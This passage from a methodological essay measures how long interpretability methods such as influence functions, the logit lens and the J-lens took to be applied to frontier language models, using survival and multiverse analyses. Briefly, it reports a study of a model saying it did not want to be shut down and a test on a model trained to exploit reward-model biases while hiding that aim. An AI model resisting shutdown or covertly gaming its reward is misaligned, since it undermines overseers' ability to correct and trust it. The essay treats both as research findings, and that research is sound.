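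The statistician Frank Hampel described influence functions in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in March 2017. In August 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The largest model previously studied this way was a vision model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues replaced $H$ with an approximation that takes much less computation to invert, and they used each training gradient they computed for dozens of queries. The lag from Koh and Liang's paper to the 52-billion-parameter model is 77 months.

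That model was not at the frontier. Grosse and colleagues call their models "far smaller than the current state-of-the-art". By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model of this size would need about 32 trillion training tokens to pass the European compute threshold, roughly 23 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

One study asked which training texts had most influenced an assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down, and the results depended on the model's size. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top text was a passage from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely and questions its crew before a dangerous manoeuvre. Results on a small model can therefore be a poor guide to a large one, so it matters when a method is first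 applied to a frontier model.

Later work has not always used larger models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* applies a related method to a model with 8 billion parameters, but searches a whole training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens, while Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of theirs. There is no known application of influence functions to a frontier model, more than nine years after Koh and Liang's paper.

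*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) presents the work of Hampel, Koh and Liang, and Grosse and colleagues as one technique, adapted to larger and larger models, but the interpretation of its results has changed. Grosse and colleagues explain that influence functions were motivated by the question of what would happen if a text were part of the training set, but turned out to answer it poorly. In 2022 Bae and colleagues reinterpreted them as approximating a more local change around the trained parameters. The 2017 and 2023 methods are therefore the same if methods are identified by their formula, but might not be if they are identified by what the result means.

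### The logit lens and its successors

The logit lens is much simpler. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in a forum post in August 2020, using GPT-2. OpenAI had already published GPT-3, so GPT-2 was no longer at the frontier. A transformer normally multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ after its last layer to get a score for every token. The logit lens does this early, at layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

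$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at that layer, norm rescales it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ranking the tokens by probability gives some idea of what the model is computing at that layer.

The shortcut works only if a layer represents concepts in roughly the same directions as the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that it is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. They tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters, so their test did not end the lag either.

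The next candidate is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, is dated July 6. The J-lens measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

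$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later. For example, when the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in one group of layers and "seven" in later ones.

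Most results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues checked the main ones on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and did some analyses on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 "a frontier model" in its system card, but a developer's own label is weak evidence. Opus 4.5 can be checked more easily against the default rule. Gringras and Salahshoor give it an ECI of 149.9, which is 11.4 points below the record in early July 2026 and just within the rule's 12-point limit. The rule also requires a model to be within 5 points of the record at release, which for Opus 4.5 was November 2025. GPT-5 had set a record of 150 that August. If the record then rose at the average pace, it was about 4 points higher by November, which would put Opus 4.5 about 4 points below it. Opus 4.5 therefore probably qualifies, though narrowly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, names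 Claude Fable 5 as the company's most capable general-access model, so none of the models studied was Anthropic's best by then.

### Whether the J-lens is a new method

If the J-lens is a form of the logit lens, 71 months passed between the logit lens's first publication and its first application to a frontier model. If the J-lens is a new method, its lag is zero, because the paper that introduced it also applied it to Claude.

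There is good evidence that the J-lens descends from the logit lens. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, turns the J-lens into the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers, and Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens a "principled refinement" of the logit lens. But they also call it "a new interpretability technique", and it draws on earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who used Jacobians to find maps between related concepts, such as one that takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet".

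A better way to decide is to ask which part of the J-lens makes it work. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. The J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated prompts, while the logit lens showed neither. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He points out that versions of the J-lens limited to a single token do only mildly better than the logit lens on Gurnee and colleagues' quantitative tests. Most of the measured improvement comes from counting effects on later tokens, which the logit lens cannot do.

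The J-lens therefore seems to be derived from the logit lens without being the same method. Derivation is weak evidence that two methods are the same, because nearly every method is derived from an earlier one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* already describes a successor to the J-lens that sorts activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each. Someone who counts every derived method as the original could keep finding new end events for the 2020 post.

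The logit lens has an end event even if the J-lens is treated as a new method, because Gurnee and colleagues also ran the original logit lens on Claude for comparison. It captured much of the same structure, though less reliably in earlier layers. The logit lens therefore has a lag of at most 71 months to a commercial model. Whether this also counts as a frontier application is less clear. The paper reports results for Sonnet 4.5 by default, and that model would need an ECI of at least 149.3 to be within 12 points of the record.

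The six-year lag is a poor measure of how hard the logit lens was to scale up. The method takes one extra matrix multiplication, and any developer could have applied it within days of reading the post. Developers may well have used it privately, or reported it in a document that nobody has checked for this purpose. Even the J-lens takes fairly little compute. Nanda and two junior colleagues fitted one to an open model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, using four prompts, though they did not check the result thoroughly.

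### Three methods under two rules

The comparison with SAEs uses a strict rule and a lenient one. Under the strict rule, a later study counts as using the same method only if it passes all three identity tests (objective, object and purpose), and its model must meet the default frontier rule. Under the lenient rule, any recognisable ancestor or refinement counts as the same method, and the model only has to be a commercial product or have at least 50 billion parameters.

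| Method | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 13 months, to GPT-4 | More than 27 years, to Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Influence functions | None known | 49 years, to the 52-billion-parameter model |
| Logit lens | At most 71 months if Claude Sonnet 4.5 qualifies, otherwise none known | 35 months, to Chinchilla |
| J-lens | 0, to Claude Opus 4.5 | Counted with the logit lens |

The lenient lags start from Olshausen and Field's work on photographs, Hampel's 1974 paper and the 2020 forum post. The logit lens has an earlier end event because DeepMind's July 2023 study of Chinchilla used logit attribution, which multiplies the outputs of individual components by the same matrix $W_U$.

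The choice of rule changes which method has the shortest lag. Under the strict rule it is the J-lens, followed by the SAE. Under the lenient rule it is the logit lens, and the SAE's lag is decades long. A lenient reader might also trace the logit lens to earlier work on stopping a network before its last layer, but that would add years to its lag rather than decades.

The identity test causes the reversal. If the start events stay in 2023, 2020 and 2017 and only the model rule is relaxed, the lag is still about 13 months for the SAE, at least 35 for the logit lens and 77 for influence functions. Apart from the J-lens, that is the same order as under the strict rule. The frontier rule barely changes the SAE's lag, but whether influence functions have a lag at all depends on it.

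Splitting methods finely enough would make the comparison pointless. If the version of influence functions that Grosse and colleagues developed counted as a new method, and their largest model counted as frontier, the lag would be zero, as it is for TopK SAEs.

Coverage is also hard to hold equal across methods. The J-lens can read every layer, but its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The sparse combinations of token directions it identifies account for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations, compared with at least 65 percent for the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The J-lens looks only for concepts that the model could put into words, so the lower figure doesn't make it a worse method. Influence functions have no comparable sites. Their coverage depends on which parameters and how much of the training data they include, and Grosse and colleagues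 included only the MLP parameters. The only coverage rule that fits all three methods is whether each did on the large model what its first publication claimed for the small one.

### Methods with no end event

Average lags usually leave out methods with no known application to a frontier model. This makes the averages too low, because methods with long lags are the most likely not to have been applied yet.

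In an invented example of five methods, three were first applied to a frontier model 8, 17 and 33 months after publication. The other two have still not been applied to one after 24 and 48 months, so their lags are censored. The median of the three completed lags is 17 months, but this leaves out the two censored lags, which are both already longer than that.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which two statisticians published in 1958, uses the censored lags for as long as they provide information. At each time $t_i$ when a method is applied, it divides the number applied, $d_i$, by the number still waiting just before, $n_i$. The estimated share of methods still waiting after time $t$ is

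$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Months since publication | Still waiting just before | Applied | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 17 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 33 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |

Only two methods remain in the count just before month 33, because the one with 24 months of follow-up has dropped out. The median is the first time the share falls to one half or below, which is 33 months, almost twice the median of the completed lags.

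The estimate is still rough. The median for these five methods must be between 24 and 33 months, depending on when the fourth method is applied. The Kaplan–Meier figure is an estimate for the wider group that the five are supposed to represent, and five cases are weak evidence about any group. Without the method that has waited 48 months, the estimated share would fall to exactly one half at month 17, and the median would drop back to 17.

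A mean is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how long the last methods will wait. One can instead calculate the average time spent waiting during the first 48 months, which is the area under the curve:

$$8(1)+9(0.8)+16(0.6)+15(0.3)=29.3$$

The mean of the three completed lags is 19.3 months.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that methods with short follow-up have the same distribution of lags as the rest. This is doubtful if developers have recently become faster at trying new methods. If developers never apply most interpretability methods to a frontier model, which seems likely, the curve levels off above one half and there is no median lag. The right summary is then the share of methods applied within a stated time.

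The calculation also requires censoring dates based on actual searches. A method should count as unapplied at 48 months only if someone has searched for applications up to that point. The "None known" entry in the comparison table does not meet this standard, so the calculation cannot yet include influence functions with a censored lag of nine years.

### Famous and recent methods

Kaplan–Meier cannot correct for methods that are missing from the list. In an invented example, researchers publish 40 methods in one year, and developers apply 10 of them to a frontier model within two years. Someone who collects methods from system cards will find only those 10, each with a completed lag. Their median lag might be a year, even though three quarters of the published methods were not applied within two years.

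A fair list has to start from first publications, for example every interpretability method presented at one conference in a given year. A broad review is a more convenient source, but reviews also favour methods that people remember. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions influence functions alongside several other ways of tracing a model's decisions to its inputs or training data. It places influence functions in an older line of research than mechanistic interpretability, so a list limited to mechanistic methods might exclude the slowest of the three methods compared here.

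Recent methods create a different bias, because not enough time has passed to observe their long lags. Suppose that in every year, half of new methods take 6 months to reach a frontier model and half take 30. By October 2026, all methods from January 2020 have completed lags, with a mean of 18 months. Methods from January 2025 have had only 21 months, so only the fast ones have completed lags, with a mean of 6 months. Lags therefore appear to have fallen by two thirds. Comparing the share of methods applied within 12 months correctly shows no change, since it is one half in both years.

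The very short lags of 2026 do not by themselves show that the field has sped up, because any method first published that year and applied to a frontier model by October must have a short lag. The J-lens has a lag of zero and natural language autoencoders have a negative lag. Both came from Anthropic, which could try them on its own best models immediately. Two of the outside reviewers, Dehaene and Naccache, had discussed the J-lens results with Anthropic since the end of May, about five weeks before publication. These cases may mean that large developers now invent more methods themselves.

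### Reporting every defensible combination

Choosing one set of rules hides how much the result depends on them. Psychologists have faced a similar problem because they can clean and code the same data in many reasonable ways. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed running the analysis on every reasonable version of the data and reporting all the results (*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, 2016). When they did this for a published study of fertility, religion and political attitudes, statistical significance often depended on how they had processed the data.

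In a multiverse analysis of a lag, each version combines rules for dating the two events. Five choices with three options each would give 243 combinations, but many would be inconsistent, such as dating one event by a conference paper and the other by a web article. A multiverse analysis is meant to include only choices that someone could defend, so the inconsistent combinations should be removed first.

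In a small example for SAEs, the lag runs from the first success on a trained model to the first application to a large model, covering one site. The first success may or may not need a baseline, and the large model may need to pass the frontier rule or only be commercial. These four combinations give lags of 309, 325, 387 and 403 days, and using preprint dates for both ends gives 265. The example excludes the usual figure of 230 days because it measures one team's progress rather than the method's.

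The median of these five lags is 325 days, but it is not a best estimate in the ordinary sense, because the combinations are not independent measurements and the median depends on how many similar options the author includes. For example, including a sixth lag, the 249 days from the September 2023 preprint to the web article on Claude 3 Sonnet, lowers the median to 317 days. The range and the reason for each result are more informative.

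To compare methods, an author can apply each combination to all of them and report how often each method comes first. This would show when a ranking depends on a single identity test, as it does for the SAE and the logit lens. It would also prevent the author from applying a strict rule to one method and a lenient one to another.

### A minimum record for a published lag

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers that evaluate AI models, so that readers can tell exactly what the researchers tested. A lag needs a shorter record, and the example is for the SAE lag under the default rules.

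| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start event | Document, link, date and type of date | *Minor sparse coding update*, slides, April 30, 2023, first public version |
| End event | The same | OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, preprint, June 6, 2024, first public version |
| Identity test | What counts as the same method, and the nearest work excluded | An SAE that finds features in a trained transformer in order to resolve superposition; excludes Yun and colleagues, March 2021 |
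| Frontier rule | The rule, the dates on which it was applied and the edition of any index | Within 5 ECI points of the record at release and 12 at publication; July 2026 table |
| Coverage | Sites, and a measure of fidelity | Residual stream at one layer; with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 matched a model trained with 10 percent of its compute |
| Kind of use | Private run, published demonstration, pre-release assessment or continuous use | Published demonstration |
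| Lag and range | The main figure, and the results of other defensible rules | 403 days; 249 to 403 |

If there is no end event, the record should give the date of the last search and the places searched. The lag can then be included in a Kaplan–Meier calculation as censored on that date, and a later author can continue the search from there.
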